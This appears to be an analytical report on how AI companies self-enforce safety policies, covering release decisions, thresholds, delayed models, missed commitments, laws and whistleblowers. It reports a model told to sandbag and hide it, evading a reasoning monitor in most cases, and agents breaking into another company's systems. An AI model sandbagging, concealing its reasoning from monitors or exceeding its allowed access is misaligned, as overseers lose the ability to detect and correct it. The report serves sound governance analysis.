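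The release decision required more discretion than the rating. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning revealed. When researchers told it to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of cases, compared with nearly all cases for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI conceded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably if the model attempted it. It released Astra anyway, relying partly on tests in which the model broke fewer rules than Sol. The framework sets no minimum for how well a monitor must work, so leadership could accept this risk without violating the framework.

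OpenAI did create a more definite rule for stopping individual tasks. Automated monitors watch training and testing, and the company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the task unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent might therefore operate for an hour after being flagged, which would still be a large improvement because the attack on Hugging Face had gone on for days. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented containment during research, monitoring during internal use and protection after release as parts of one system.

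It is less clear who inside OpenAI is responsible for catastrophic risk as a whole. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that at the end of July the company disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says that the leaders for cyber, biological and self-improvement risks all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams now handle each risk area. That arrangement may work well, but an official assessing OpenAI's internal controls would want to know who can object when several moderate risks add up to a serious one.

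### A biology threshold not crossed

Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion in November 2026, when it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, for novel weapons. It already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgement but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

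The judgement depended on discretion because a company can assess the danger only indirectly, through evidence such as laboratory puzzles and expert opinion, and must decide how much that evidence proves. Two reviewers could apply Anthropic's threshold honestly and reach different answers. If a model designs proteins better than most specialists but plans experiments badly, one reviewer might conclude that an expert could supply the missing planning, while another might treat the weakness as a barrier.

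OpenAI's assessment of Astra's biological abilities required similar choices. OpenAI had previously used three tests of whether a model could help an expert design something new and dangerous. It retired two of them, added three others, and found that Astra stayed below the Critical level on all four. OpenAI considered the new tests more informative, and it still published the results of the old ones. But OpenAI, which wanted to sell the model, also chose the tests, set the pass marks and decided when to replace the tests.

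Discretion can also lead to more caution. Astra exceeded OpenAI's pass marks on three of four tests for the lower biology level, although two of those tests may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI treated the model as High anyway, but noted that laboratory studies might later change that conclusion. Neither company's finding looks unreasonable, but an outsider who disagreed with Anthropic could not point to a numerical threshold that Mythos 5.2 had exceeded.

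### Models that companies held back

Companies have delayed or limited models for safety reasons several times, and at least one case was expensive.

| Date | Company | What it held back | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI | The full version of GPT-2, a text generator | Nine months |
| 2022 | Anthropic | The first version of Claude | Until March 2023 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | A model for anyone to download | Just under a month, for more safety tests |
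| July–August 2026 | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | Two weeks; longer for the largest run |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | Selected organisations only |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Astra's most advanced cyber abilities | A small group of testers first |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | General release of new advanced models | Paused |

Anthropic's decision to hold back a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 is the best evidence that a company will give up money. It held the chatbot back partly because it feared setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November and became the best-known company in the field. Anthropic had no published safety policy at the time, so its restraint came from its founders' convictions rather than a rule. Once ChatGPT was out, Anthropic had less reason to wait, and it began selling Claude four months later.

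The restrictions of September 2026 cost the companies less. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI announced theirs within hours of each other. A customer who disliked OpenAI's limits therefore could not simply buy an unrestricted equivalent from Anthropic. Both companies could also sell a slightly safer version to the public, so they gave up only part of the revenue by limiting access.

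OpenAI's training pause was a real sacrifice, and the company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". But it began after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, when governments and the press were watching. A policy promise would have been more impressive if it had led OpenAI to pause in the same way before the breach, when staff had seen two warnings.

### Promises kept late or not at all

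Most recorded failures concern reports and tests, which cost companies much less than holding back a model. Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro is one example. OpenAI released its research agent, Deep Research, on 2 February 2025 but did not publish the system card until 25 February. Two months later it released GPT-4.1 without one, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI promised a final safety framework by 10 May 2025 but did not publish it until August, and the Midas Project pointed out the missed deadline.

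Sometimes a company runs its safety tests but shortens them. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and had invited staff to the launch party before it had the results. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

Companies can also fail to deliver resources they have promised. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control future, much more capable systems. Fortune reported the following year that the team had never received close to that amount. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team.

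These cases could be a biased sample, because journalists notice broken promises more than kept ones. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) instead examines all sixteen companies that made commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The eight commitments covered matters such as outside testing, security and the labelling of AI-generated content. Wang and colleagues turned them into a detailed scoring scheme and graded each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

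OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54 per cent. Because the study relied on public disclosures, a company that protected its weights well but did not disclose this would have scored zero. The scores are therefore better evidence of how much outsiders can verify than of how companies behave. They also do not cover the promise that matters most here, to hold back a dangerous model.

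The commitments made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 were closer to that. Sixteen companies, later twenty, agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, and to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The twelve companies whose policies Stelling and colleagues scored were all signatories, which suggests that about eight had published nothing comparable months after the deadline. Outsiders can easily count which companies have published a framework, but they cannot tell how often a company should have stopped a model and did not, unless it publishes its test results and its thresholds are definite.

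### Laws that turn promises into duties

California's SB 53 may have turned promises that were voluntary in 2024 into legal duties. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex shows the kind of promise a court would have to interpret. According to Fortune (2026), the missing safeguards are meant to protect against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

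OpenAI's defence depends on a condition about long-range autonomy that is not in the framework's list of safeguards for a High cyber model. The list requires protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use. But the description of the risk beside the list mentions such autonomy, and another table discusses the same protection under the heading of long-range autonomy. The complaint's reading fits the wording slightly better, but OpenAI's is not absurd, and a state official might hesitate to go to court over $1 million.

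A company can also choose which promises to put in the legally relevant document. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for California's law and the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) explained that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach but included practices beyond current legal requirements. If the instruction to halt development appears only in the older framework, OpenAI could argue that the state can't enforce it. A law that penalises broken promises also gives lawyers a reason to word them loosely. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, says that risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life.

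### Investors, customers and outside assessors

Investors mostly want growth, but a company that sells shares to the public becomes liable for misleading them. If OpenAI told investors that it would halt development at a certain threshold and then didn't, shareholders could sue after an accident that sank the share price. The potential damages would far exceed a state fine. However, a lawyer can reduce this risk by disclosing that the policy is subject to change.

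Customers have mixed interests too. A bank does not want an agent that breaks into other firms' systems, and OpenAI lets business customers receive alerts when its monitors suspect an agent of acting outside its instructions. But the same customers complain when a monitor stops legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction at first than it ultimately intended, and it plans to reduce the interruptions. The Pentagon, a large customer, punished Anthropic for restricting how the military could use its models.

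Outside assessors could strengthen the policies by making breaches harder to hide. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The terms cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. An assessor working inside the company has a much better chance of noticing ignored warnings than one who gets a finished model for four days. But under the 2025 framework, the chief executive would still decide what to do about the findings.

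### Resignations as testimony

Employees are outsiders' best source on how a policy works in practice, and some have left in protest. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (*AISN #81*, 2026), he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10 per cent for the risk of extinction within a decade, but judged current models low-risk. His estimate supports Coxon's fear of extinction but not the charge of irresponsibility. Anthropic answers that charge in its policy by arguing against stopping AI development alone.

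David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) quotes him as calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Robinson's testimony is more useful than a general warning because whoever writes the safety reports sees what the tests found and what the company decided to publish. OpenAI had slowed down that summer, which supports its reply. But Robinson could still be right about the culture, because a company with poor habits may stop after a serious accident.

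Neither departure proves that a company broke a particular rule. People who resign are not typical of those who stay. Those who stay may know as much and disagree, or may have valuable shares to protect. In 2024 the news site Vox revealed OpenAI exit agreements under which former staff could lose vested shares for criticising the company, and OpenAI then dropped the agreements.

SB 53 now protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. It also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. A document showing that leadership had overridden a failed test might well qualify, but a complaint that the culture is broken would probably be too general. Resignation can embarrass a company into changing, but it also removes someone who would have objected to the next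 release.

### One company in all three roles

The case against self-enforcement is that one company sets the standard, tests its own models and decides what to do about the results, so a single pressure can weaken all three steps and the losses multiply. To use invented numbers, suppose that in calm times the standard covers 80 per cent of dangerous conduct, the tests catch 80 per cent of that, and leadership corrects 80 per cent of what the tests catch. The company then corrects 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, of dangerous conduct. If a rival's launch leads it to loosen a threshold, shorten the tests and excuse a bad result, each figure might fall to 50 per cent, and the company would correct only 12.5 per cent. If outsiders set the standard and ran the tests, and the pressure affected only the release decision, the figure would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 32 per cent.

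The cases of restraint show that companies sometimes act against their commercial interest, and that an internal effector can work quickly. OpenAI cut off risky research tasks as soon as it learned of its role in the breach, while the European Commission sent its first letters three weeks after its powers took effect. No public authority could have paused a training run in a private data centre as fast as the people running it.

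But most of those delays lasted weeks, and several followed a public incident or left the company with a version to sell. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind is known to have held back a finished model for many months while a close rival sold an equivalent. Anthropic's wait in 2022 came closest, but it ended soon after the rival product appeared. Its pause of November 2026 may be a better test, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in the same month. If Anthropic keeps the pause while losing customers, that will be much stronger evidence than any clause in its policy.

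Faults elsewhere in a regime are also easily mistaken for effector weaknesses. OpenAI failed to stop its agents in early July mainly because its leaders had not grasped what the warnings meant. This was a failure of detection, which can happen even in a company willing to stop a dangerous model. In Anthropic's biology case, a clearer threshold would have left less to leadership's discretion.

The most direct remedy for a weak internal effector is to give someone else a veto. OpenAI's charity already has one, through the board committee that can halt a release. The committee's members do not report to the chief executive, and they could have blocked Astra in September. There is no publicly known case of them stopping a model.
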